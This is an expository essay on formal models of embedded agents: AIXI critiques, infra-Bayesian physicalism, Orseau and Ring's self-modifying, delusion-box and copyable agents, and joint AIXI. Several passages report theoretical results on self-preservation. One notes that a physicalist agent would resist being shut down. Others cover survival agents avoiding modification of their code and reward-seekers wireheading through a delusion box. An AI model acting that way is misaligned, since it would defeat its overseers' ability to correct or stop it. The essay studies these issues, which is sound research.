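Acting in the world adds a difficulty, which Soares illustrates with a variant of his thermometer game. The agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation to open the box and take all ten, but the box destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot. In AIXI's setting, one compares actions by feeding each to the same program. Here, different actions come from different amounts of thinking, and the thinking itself changes the result. To score the agent, one has to decide what it could have done.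 But if the agent and the world are both deterministic, the agent will only ever take one action, and Soares asks what it means to say what "would happen" if it took another.

### The updateless reply

Some readers thought that updateless decision theory had already solved the problem. In this theory, an agent has access to its own source code and chooses a whole policy in advance by working out how the world would turn out if this code, wherever it is running, followed each possible policy. The agent doesn't need to assume a boundary around itself, because its code is part of the world. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, V_V suggested giving AIXItl a copy of its own code so that it could recognize itself inside the programs it examines. Another commenter, cousin_it, noted that this needs no special language, since standard techniques let a program refer to its own full text.

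These techniques give the agent its code, but not a way to recognize that code in a world made of quantum fields. They also leave open Soares's question about actions that never happen. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, commenting under the name Squark, believed she had a formalism that "closes the gap" between updateless decision theory and naturalized induction. In a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, she explained that the agent starts with an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules. It maps every other hypothesis onto this model, so it never has to divide a hypothesis into a universe and a bridge.

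Kosoy later developed a different theory with Alexander Appel. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) describes it as a formal theory of naturalized induction and explains why they don't simply adopt updateless decision theory. Updateless decision theory would hold the agent responsible for every copy of its code, including copies started with false memories. An agent that has to allow for such copies can't trust its memory, so it can't learn.

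### The towel on the camera

Kosoy and Appel's case against AIXI doesn't depend on the agent dying. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera for the first time, and every pixel goes black. One possible program simulates ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, then changes a constant of nature. For AIXI, this program is only slightly longer than one that simulates ordinary physics throughout, because "all pixels are black" is a short description of a percept. Described in terms of particles, a towel covering a particular camera is a very complicated event, and a physicist would dismiss the idea that it could change the laws of nature.

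Programs that add exceptions to physics are longer and so get less weight. AIXI would therefore still mostly expect the usual physics to continue, although there are many possible exceptions and their weights add up. The example shows that AIXI gives such exceptions far too much weight, but not that it would usually act on them.

Kosoy and Appel also consider the obvious defence that the bound on prediction errors lets AIXI learn its place in the world quickly. They reply that the remaining mistakes may be rare but important, as when the robot opens its own casing. Practical learning algorithms may also learn complex things much more slowly than this bound suggests. An agent that has to guess an $n$-digit password may need up to $10^n$ attempts, although the password takes only $n$ digits to write down.

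They also object that an agent that takes its own existence for granted cannot count evolution's explanation of that existence as evidence for the theory. They add that such an agent may be open to manipulation. A superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could simulate the agent's surroundings and make the link between the simulation and the agent's percepts unusually simple. The agent might then become confident that it lived in the simulation, and the simulator could use this to make it do something irreversible in the real world.

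### How a physicalist agent finds itself

In this theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. The physical part is a set $\Phi$ of possible histories. Each hypothesis can describe these in its own terms, such as tiles, atoms or quantum fields. The computational part is a set $\Gamma$ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. For example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63 in one universe and 42 in another. A hypothesis can connect the two parts, for example by requiring that the number on a computer's screen be the output of the program the computer is running.

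These beliefs are sets of distributions, like the credal sets in Wyeth and Hutter's work on ignorance, and the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than one. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. It can therefore assume nothing about a program's output and consider what the world would look like for each possible output.

Kosoy and Appel's main tool, the bridge transform, uses this to work out which programs the world is running. It turns a belief about pairs $(\gamma,\phi)$, where $\gamma$ is a computational universe and $\phi$ a physical history, into a belief about triples $(\gamma,\alpha,\phi)$, where $\alpha$ is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical history. If a program has the same output in every member of $\alpha$, the world is running that program.

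*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) restates the definition in two conditions. First, $\gamma$ must always belong to $\alpha$. Second, if one replaces every $\gamma$ with another computational universe according to any fixed rule, and discards the cases where the replacement lies outside $\alpha$, the result must still be a belief about $\gamma$ and $\phi$ that the original hypothesis allowed. In other words, if physics leaves an output open, one can change that output without contradicting any of the hypothesis's claims about physics.

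Under one hypothesis, a program returns either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with a probability of 90% if it returns 1 and 30% if it returns 0. Both cases give at least a 30% chance that the lamp is on and at least a 10% chance that it is off, so they overlap by 40%. The bridge transform then gives a probability of at most 40% that the world isn't running the program. If the lamp were always on for 1 and always off for 0, there would be no overlap, and the world would certainly be running the program.

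The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code, which takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of testing whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent compares what would happen if its code, given a red room as input, returned "lift the left hand" with what would happen if it returned "lift the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. Cai could use this method to search for itself in the grid instead of assuming that it is the tile in the middle.

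The agent chooses a policy by comparing worst-case expected losses. It counts an action as its own only if its code has also run in the world on every earlier stage of the remembered history. This excludes copies with false memories, which Kosoy and Appel saw as a problem in updateless decision theory.

### What such an agent can care about

The theory also offers an answer to Soares's question about diamonds. The agent's losses depend only on which programs the world is running and what they return, never directly on physical states. A diamond maximizer would therefore want the world to run simulations of the physics that defines diamond, with plenty of diamond in them. If its goals referred directly to quantum fields, it would need another bridge rule from fields to diamonds, and the towel problem would return in a new form. A drawback is that this agent values a simulated diamond as much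 as a real one.

Copies of the agent don't count separately either. For the agent, a world that runs its code eighty times on the same input is no different from a world that runs it once. Kosoy defends this by asking what counts as a copy. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear whether one computer counts as two if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires.

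The strangest consequence is the monotonicity principle, which prevents the agent from wanting a program not to run. A more detailed description of the world can always reveal more computations. Quantum fields, for example, might consist of something smaller that runs programs nobody knows about. So the bridge transform never rules out that a given program is running. Because the agent prepares for the worst case, it must assume that any program it dislikes is running, whatever it does.

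It follows that a selfish agent of this kind, unlike AIXI, would rank death as the worst possible outcome on any scale of rewards, and that extra copies of itself could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel point out that this is a reason not to expect such an agent to let people shut it down. It also conflicts with human preferences, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that an agent that can never be certain what follows its death may not rank it last after all. Their other suggestion is to accept the principle. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory, though the theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction.

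*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative" version of the bridge transform. This version starts from the beliefs in which physics settles as few computations as possible, so an agent can be confident that some program isn't running and can prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered an easy fix of this kind in 2021, but warned that it would break a useful property of their theory. Under that property, a more detailed description of the world can only narrow the agent's uncertainty, and they expected its loss to interfere with learning.

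### Whether an informal alternative can count against AIXI

Long before this theory existed, Xia had objected that "let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". Xia noted that Rob hadn't shown mathematically that a prior over simple worlds and simple bridges would lead to better results, and that his proposal might have even worse undiscovered flaws. Rob agreed that the worry was completely reasonable, but said it didn't make AIXI any less flawed. Xia answered that this isn't much of a flaw if it is impossible to do better.

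Rob is right about the representation claim. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is missing from its own class would stand even if every alternative failed. The behaviour claim doesn't need a finished rival either, because AIXI's definition is enough to work out what ordinary AIXI does next to a magnet. But the foundation claim says that a sound theory must start somewhere else, and Xia's objection to that claim is a good one. In 2014 nobody could show that another starting point would do better. A year later, Soares still had no way to score an embedded predictor, so there was no agreed measure of "better".

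Kosoy and Appel's theory meets part of the objection. It has exact definitions, including a measure of intelligence for physicalist agents, and it derives the bridge from the agent's own code without a separate rule. But it has no counterpart to AIXI at the top of that scale, because an uncomputable agent has no source code to look for. Kosoy and Appel expect that computable agents can reach any finite score by searching through policies using their own code.

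The theory had not yet produced the better results that Xia asked for. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 article proves no bounds on the agent's losses. She expected at least a simple bound to hold: if the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without incurring any loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. By the time of her later review, she had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new faults in it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to physics, calls it "still somewhat tentative".

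Kosoy also thinks that several of the problems the critics raise don't require physicalism, at least to begin with. Researchers can study self-improvement, for example, by giving an ordinary Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent a computer to experiment with. She told Filan that physicalism mostly provides something "similar to having a better prior". This agrees with Bensinger's view that AIXI's fault lies in its prior, but gives less support to his conclusion that the whole framework must be abandoned.

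## Formal models that place the agent inside its environment

Researchers in universal AI began removing the boundary between agent and world two years before MIRI's posts. Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, and Mark Ring, who worked at the Swiss institute IDSIA, designed AIXI-like agents whose code the world can read, change or even run. Their first two models appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). A year later, Orseau and Ring made a mild form of the behaviour claim in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warning that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

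In an interview for MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau called the step obvious, since people who work with robots know that the real world has no such boundary. Like AIXI's other defenders, though, he thought an agent in the older framework could foresee what an anvil would do to its sensors and limbs. He considered that framework quite safe as long as the robot's brain cannot break or age and is immune to heat, magnets and drugs. Without that protection, the agent may start to compute differently from how it assumes it will.

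### When the environment can read the code

In the model of Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the environment can read the agent's code but cannot change it. Only the agent can do that. Each of its actions has two parts, a move $a$ in the world and a program $c'$ that will choose the next action. If $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ the history after the next observation $o$, the action has the value

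$$v(h,\langle a,c'\rangle)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h\langle a,c'\rangle)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c'(h'))\,\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the agent's probability for each observation, $u$ is a utility function that scores histories between 0 and 1, and $w$ is a weight that depends on how far ahead the score lies. AIXI's formula has a maximum where this one has $c'(h')$. This agent expects the new program to choose the next action, so it can foresee that a bad program will act badly. The program still runs outside the world, on a device with unlimited speed.

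An environment that can read an agent's code can reward or punish the agent for that code. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* concludes that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. In Soares's Botworld game, the trader Omega is a milder example because it deals only with robots that carry a particular program.

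Orseau and Ring use the model to test what they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist, whom the agent trusts completely, offers an operation that will make it forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, but also as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. Suppose a reward-seeking agent expects 60 points over the next 100 cycles if it goes on thinking, 100 points if the operation succeeds, and none if it fails. With a 90% chance of success, the operation has an expected value of 90 points, so the agent accepts. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that is wrong about the offer does very badly, because it can no longer act.

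Orseau and Ring argue that agents seeking a goal or knowledge will also give up their intelligence if the environment offers them enough of what they seek. An agent whose only aim is to keep its original code refuses. The reward-seeking agent values its intelligence only as a way to get reward, so accepting is not a mistake by its own standard. Bensinger hoped that an agent that understood its own hardware would take threats to its reasoning seriously, but this agent understands exactly what will happen to its reasoning and still accepts.

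### Three ways to value a future change

The gambit leaves the agent's aims alone and pays it to stop thinking. Other modifications replace the aims. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, gave AIXI a utility function instead of a reward signal and asked what the agent should do when something may overwrite that function. (Anja Heinisch was then a visiting fellow at the institute that became MIRI.)

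A commenter on her post suggested a small game in which an agent sends two signals, one after the other, each either A or B. Under its present utility function, the sequence AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. The agent knows in advance that a program will swap the values of AA and AB between the two signals. Whatever it sends first, it will send B second, because B will then have the higher value.

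Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later distinguished three value functions, which correspond closely to agents that Heinisch and her commenters had discussed. (Hutter is one of the four authors.) All three have the form

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(h')\,\bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later utility and $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow. A hedonistic agent uses for $u$ whichever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will continue. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified self will do.

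| Agent | First signal | Reason | Value of the outcome by the original function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | A | AB will be worth 10 after the change | −1 |
| Ignorant | A | It expects to send A again and get 10 | −1 |
| Realistic | B | It will send B next, and BB is better than AB | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent will give itself a utility function that is always satisfied, if it can. An ignorant agent believes that no modification affects its future behaviour, so it has no reason to make or avoid such a change and may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only changes that keep its behaviour optimal by its current utility function. So an agent can be safe with access to its own code if it foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals.

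This guarantee assumes that the world does not respond to the modification. The reward-seeking agent in Orseau and Ring's equation is realistic, since it foresees what its new program will do and keeps its utility function. It still accepts the gambit because the environment reads its new code and rewards the change. Heinisch considered a version in which the simpleton also gets a utility function that is always at its maximum. The hedonistic agent accepts this version if it gains more later than it loses now, while the realistic agent refuses because it places no value on satisfying the new function.

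### When the environment can write to memory and code

AIXI has a perfect record of its history. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment change this record, and found environments in which only random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose a door opens when the last two buttons the agent pressed were different, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every press. A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same memory, so it keeps pressing the same button and never opens the door. An agent that chooses between two buttons by flipping a coin opens the door on about half its presses after the first. With an intact memory, a deterministic agent could open it on every press after the first by alternating buttons.

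Orseau told Muehlhauser that it seems difficult in general for an agent to notice such tampering, and that hiding the memory from attackers only delays them. Hardened AIXI does not protect against such tampering, because it recalculates its past actions but still depends on an accurate record of its percepts.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the second of the 2011 papers, also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The value equation changes in one place. The agent still proposes a program $c'$, but the environment returns a program $c$, and $c$ chooses the next action:

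$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\bigr].$$

The rest of the observation is $o''$. An agent in this model can lose its code to an accident or an enemy, which is what Ring and Orseau mean by mortality. They also give the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its observations before they reach it. The box represents any shortcut a capable agent could use to interfere with its own inputs.

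A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. After that, the agent can gain only its own safety from the world. Ring and Orseau therefore compare it with a survival agent, which scores 1 in each cycle when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

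In a simple case, the only possible programs are the original one and a simpleton that sets the box to show 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so an agent that already knows its environment acts the same way whether it seeks reward or survival. Ring and Orseau expect something similar in more realistic cases, but they argue for this without proving it. The result also depends on what the simpleton does. If it left the box showing 1, the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to prevent its own replacement. This agent does whatever brings more reward, which is why it guards its code in one paper and gives it up in the other.

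Ring and Orseau also show that a survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its code, can stop learning because it avoids modification. In one environment, action 1 is safe, and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never tries action 0 again, so it would never find out if the action became harmless. Yudkowsky had predicted the opposite failure for AIXI, that it would destroy itself out of curiosity.

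Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the delusion box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. It still has to protect its code to keep choosing well, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best kind of agent to build, but they don't consider whether people would be safe around it.

### Agents that can be copied

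A computer program can also exist in several places at once. Two papers by Orseau in a later volume from the same conference series, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014), model this. The first presents the multi-slot framework, in which the environment contains several slots that can each hold an agent, and the environment can copy an agent into another slot or delete it. The second applies the framework to teleportation, in which the environment copies an agent to a new slot and then deletes the original.

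An ordinary value function adds up the rewards in one future history. After copying, there are two such histories, so the designer has to decide whose rewards count. In simplified form, if $V_i$ is the expected reward in slot $i$, the agent's value is

$$V=\sum_i w_i V_i,$$

and the weights $w_i$ express a definition of identity. One definition ties the agent to the slot it occupies now. Another ties it to its program and memory, so that every slot holding a copy counts, for example in equal shares.

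Suppose the agent expects 10 points in its present slot and 16 in the new one.

| Option | Value if the agent is its slot | Value if the agent is its program and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 |
| Copy and keep both | 10 | 13 |
| Teleport | 0 | 16 |

Teleportation is death if the agent is defined as its slot, but it is the best of the three options if the agent is defined as its program and memory. The agent can't determine beforehand which definition is right by observation, because the physical events are the same under both. The question doesn't arise in AIXI's formula, which has a single stream of percepts, all belonging to AIXI.

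Orseau told Muehlhauser that if an AI can split itself into many parts on many machines, it is not clear what would make those parts a single agent. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* avoids this question by marking out the agent only at the first moment.

### From a value function to bits in the world

The derivation begins with an ordinary policy $\pi$, which stands outside the environment and picks actions:

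$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(hao)+V(\pi,hao)\bigr].$$

The weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1 over the whole future, and $\rho$ is now the designers' best model of the world, which can be a universal prior adjusted to include everything they know. Legg based his measure of intelligence on this same value, but with reward in place of utility.

A real machine designed to maximize this value would compute for ever and never act. Orseau and Ring therefore add the limits of an actual computer, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work on bounded optimality. The policy gets at most $\tilde t$ steps of computation per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits for its code and memory. It sees only the latest observation, and it outputs both an action and the policy that will replace it:

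$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle}\pi_t(\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid ha_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(ha_to_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},ha_to_t)\bigr].$$

If the agent wants to remember anything, it has to write it into its next policy. The environment cannot yet reach that policy.

The next step, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, puts the agent's code and memory in the environment. The agent proposes a policy $\pi'_t$, and the environment returns the actual next one, $\pi_{t+1}$. Actions and observations no longer need symbols of their own. A camera image is just a change that the world makes to the agent's memory, and a command is something that the agent writes where the world can read it. With $h$ now standing for all the policies so far, the value is

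$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi'_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})\bigr].$$

Such an agent can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code. Orseau and Ring write that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can make such predictions "even in principle". That claim is too strong for AIXI, because its hypothesis class includes V_V's handover programs.

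In a space-embedded agent, a separate machine still works out what $\pi_t$ will do, however long that takes. The last step is to let the environment do this too. The factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, which gives the probability of what the policy will propose, becomes another probability $\rho'(\pi'_t\mid h)$ that comes from the world. There is then no reason to keep the agent's half of each cycle apart from the environment's half. If one merges the two and calls the combined rule $\rho$ again, what remains is

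$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1).$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ lists the contents of the agent's memory before step $t$, $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes step $t$, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every starting program of at most $\tilde l$ bits. The environment is now a universe, a single rule that produces everything the agent does and everything that happens to it. There is no longer a time limit $\tilde t$, because the laws of the world determine how fast the agent can think. The length limit $\tilde l$ applies only to the starting program and represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write. After that, the agent can grow, shrink or move to better hardware.

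Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the universe as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. The designers fill in a small square of cells, and the rules determine what happens next. Suppose the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

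Suppose the designers have three plans. A bare heart has a 50% chance of surviving each step, a heart inside a wall 90%, and a heart with a circuit that detects gliders and moves out of their way 95%. On average, the heart lasts 1, 9 or 19 further steps. If the circuit needs 400 cells and the designers have only 100, the best agent is the heart inside a wall. With 400 cells, it is the heart with the circuit. Sensing, learning and planning are not part of the definition, so the best agent has them only if they improve the heart's survival more than other uses of the same cells would.

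### Who chooses the first bits

In AIXI's formula, actions and percepts cross the boundary between agent and world in every cycle, whereas in this one the only crossing occurs when the designers choose $\pi_1$. The designers stand outside the universe and compare the consequences of each possible square of cells, just as AIXI compares the consequences of actions. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this. Because everything the agent later "chooses" results from the world's computation on its starting bits, they attribute genuine choice only to whatever selected those bits, such as the programmers.

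But the programmers are also part of the universe. If we include them, $\rho$ generates the programmers, their decision and the agent in a single sequence, much like the data in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Nobody outside the sequence is then left to carry out the $\arg\max$. The equation can't describe a choice made from outside the universe if the universe contains everyone who chooses. This is another form of Soares's question about actions that never happen.

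The designers also supply the utility function, the weights $\gamma_t$ and the beliefs in $\rho$. None of these needs to appear in the agent, so an agent can protect its heart without having a concept of one. The designers can even let $\pi_t$ stand for the whole grid after the first step and aim for as many live cells as possible, though this doesn't solve Soares's problem of defining diamond.

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference in a similar way. An embedded agent changes the world by calculating the effects of its actions, so its calculation has to take itself into account. Their definition scores every starting program by what happens when the world runs it, without specifying how the program should handle self-reference. The highest-scoring program handles it to whatever extent raises its score. That would be enough for designers who could do this search, but it gives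 no method to an agent that has to make a decision now.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares, two of the critics at MIRI, studied an agent that rewrites itself only if it can prove that the change is acceptable. They used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's, which had come from universal AI. If the agent's rules for reasoning about its successors are too strong, they lead to contradictions and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if the rules are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

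### Whether the model assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter write that the fully embedded model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but makes so few assumptions that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. By 2013, some people had already made a similar complaint to Orseau, that a block of bits in a world is too general a notion because an agent essentially deals with inputs and outputs. He answered that the ordinary framework also allows agents as inert as stones, since a policy can ignore its inputs and always output the same thing, and that the real world has no fixed inputs and outputs. To those who found his framework too difficult to use, he replied that they should blame the real world, not the framework.

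His point about stones is correct, but it answers only part of the complaint. AIXI's framework also allows for stones, yet it has theorems that apply to every computable environment, such as the bound on prediction errors. Those theorems use the structure that Orseau and Ring removed, since bounding a predictor's errors requires predictions and percepts to compare them with. When the agent is only a region of the world's memory, almost nothing follows about the best starting bits until someone specifies $\rho$. The best choice is a wall in one universe and a scientist in another, and all choices are equally good in a universe that erases every pattern after one step.

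Orseau and Ring did not claim to have such results. They wanted an equation whose solution would be a real, intelligent machine, and they wrote that they greatly lacked insight into $\rho$, the universe people live in. They also conceded that for narrow AI their framework might look like a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the loop of action and observation. Their definition is hard to fault as a statement of what AI designers want. It also shows that universal AI's usual tools, a weighted mixture of possible worlds and a utility to maximize, still make sense when the agent has no boundary, but it leaves naturalized induction unsolved.

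A more useful theory would therefore have to add facts about the agent's universe. Orseau and Ring give the example that our universe allows intelligent patterns to last a long time, partly because skulls protect them.

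## Predicting the agent's own actions along with its percepts

Orseau and Ring removed the boundary between agent and world but lost AIXI's learning theorems. A much smaller change is to keep the cycle of actions and percepts but use a single universal prior to predict both. Each program in the prior then outputs the whole history instead of reading the actions as input, so the same rules explain the agent's actions and percepts.

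When Wyeth first worked with Hutter, he believed he had solved MIRI's problem by having the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. He now thinks this change makes for a worse theory of intelligence. The usual argument against it is that Solomonoff's prior reliably learns only histories from a computable source, while an agent like AIXI makes uncomputable choices. But the agent makes its own choices, so it only has to predict its percepts, which may still follow computable rules given the actions. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth could find no solid proof, so he and Hutter studied it themselves under the name joint AIXI.

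### One prior for the whole history

Let $\xi_U$ be Solomonoff's prior over complete histories of actions and percepts. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, joint AIXI gives the next percept $e$ the probability

$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}.$$

Here $\nu_i$ is one hypothesis about the whole history, and $w_i$ is its starting weight. Joint AIXI plans with these probabilities the way AIXI plans with its own, by alternating sums and maxima, so it still assumes that it will control all its later actions.

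The two agents differ in how they weigh hypotheses. The factor $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability, under hypothesis $\nu_i$, of the agent's past actions and percepts and the action it is now considering. A hypothesis gains weight if it assigns those actions a high probability. In AIXI, only percepts can change a hypothesis's weight.

### When an action counts as evidence

An agent that is part of its world can treat its own action both as a way to influence the world and as evidence about it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of looking at cat pictures, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. An agent using causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, while one using evidential decision theory also considers what the action reveals about the world.

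The two theories disagree about a case in which a parasite makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. Someone offers the agent a kitten. The joint prior gives equal weight to two universes. In one, the agent has the parasite and pets kittens 80% of the time, and in the other, it is healthy and pets them 20% of the time. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth −5.

| | Chance of parasite if it pets | Chance of parasite if it refrains | Value of petting | Value of refraining |
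|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoning | 80% | 20% | −3 | −1 |
| Causal reasoning | 50% | 50% | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The evidential agent refuses the kitten, although petting it can't cause an infection. In Newcomb's problem, evidential reasoning looks better. The agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of \$900,000, against \$101,000 for taking both. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can no longer change the closed box's contents. In a 2009 survey, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are fairly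 common. For example, employers try to predict whether employees are trustworthy, and a predictor may be able to read an AI's source code, as Omega partly does in Soares's Botworld game.

Joint AIXI reasons evidentially because its weights depend on the action it is considering. It doesn't count the actions it plans to take later as evidence, which Wyeth and Hutter call somewhat short-sighted. The 2015 paper also defines an agent that treats its whole future policy as evidence.

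The calculation divides by an action's probability, so it works only if the prior gives every action a nonzero probability. Solomonoff's prior does, which gives joint AIXI a formal answer to Soares's question about actions that never happen. That answer may not be a good one, because if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain what it will do, its predictions about any other action come from hypotheses that had almost no weight. Wyeth lists this as an open question for a related agent.

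### An environment that copies the last action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on what they call the simplest environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice, so its history might begin 00 11 00 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly learn this pattern, but they prove that for some infinite sequence of choices, the probability Solomonoff's prior assigns to the correct copied bit does not converge to 1. Wyeth and Hutter apply this theorem to joint AIXI.

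Every hypothesis must predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After 100 cycles, the hypotheses could include a program that copies whatever the agent does and one that prints exactly the history so far and then outputs nothing more.

| | Copies every action, which it expects to be a coin flip | Prints this history, then falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 40 bits |
| Penalty for predicting 100 actions | 100 bits | None |
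| Total for joint AIXI | 110 bits | 40 bits |
| Total for AIXI, which treats actions as input | 10 bits | 40 bits |

AIXI gives the copying program $2^{30}$ times the weight of the silent one, whereas joint AIXI gives the silent program $2^{70}$ times the weight of the copying one. Joint AIXI's weighting usually does no harm, because some other program of about 40 bits will print the same history and then continue correctly. To make joint AIXI fail, an adversary has to find histories for which such programs have little weight.

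Lattimore and colleagues show how to do this. The adversary picks a number $n$ and runs all programs in parallel. Whenever the programs that print a particular next bit reach a total weight of more than $2^{-n}$, the adversary chooses the other bit. Each choice excludes at least $2^{-n}$ of the weight, so the process stops after at most $2^n$ bits. By then, neither possible next bit has more than $2^{-n}$ of the weight. But a short program that contains $n$ can print the same string by repeating the procedure. After printing the last bit, this program searches forever for another. Its weight is roughly $1/n^2$, so for $n=30$ the programs that do print another bit have about 1/600,000 as much weight in total, ignoring constant factors.

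The adversary joins many such strings together and writes every bit twice, so that programs stop producing output after an action and before its copy. The doubling weakens the effect. Joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward never drops below a fixed positive level, but it falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If the shortfall is 10%, then after 50 occurrences joint AIXI has given the full series of rewards a probability of at most about 0.5%, which keeps falling towards zero. AIXI's probability for the same rewards can never fall below the weight of its copying program, about 1/1,000 in the table. Joint AIXI therefore lacks AIXI's protection against large total errors. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI can also do arbitrarily worse than joint AIXI on some histories, because actions are sometimes useful evidence.

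The missing probability is the probability of silence, not of the wrong reward. If we interpret silence as death, as Martin and colleagues propose, then in an environment where nothing can harm it, joint AIXI would keep assigning some probability to its imminent death.

The theorem may also depend on the exact choice of prior. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use a broader definition of a universal prior and think the failure occurs for only some of the priors that meet it.

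### Sharing out the missing probability

Solomonoff preferred a normalized prior, which divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. Normalizing turns the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 from the earlier example into 8/9 and 1/9. Normalization had hardly mattered in earlier theorems about prediction, but here it determines whether prediction succeeds. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the environment is deterministic and never stops responding, the probability that the normalized joint prior assigns to the correct percept tends to 1, whatever actions an adversary chooses.

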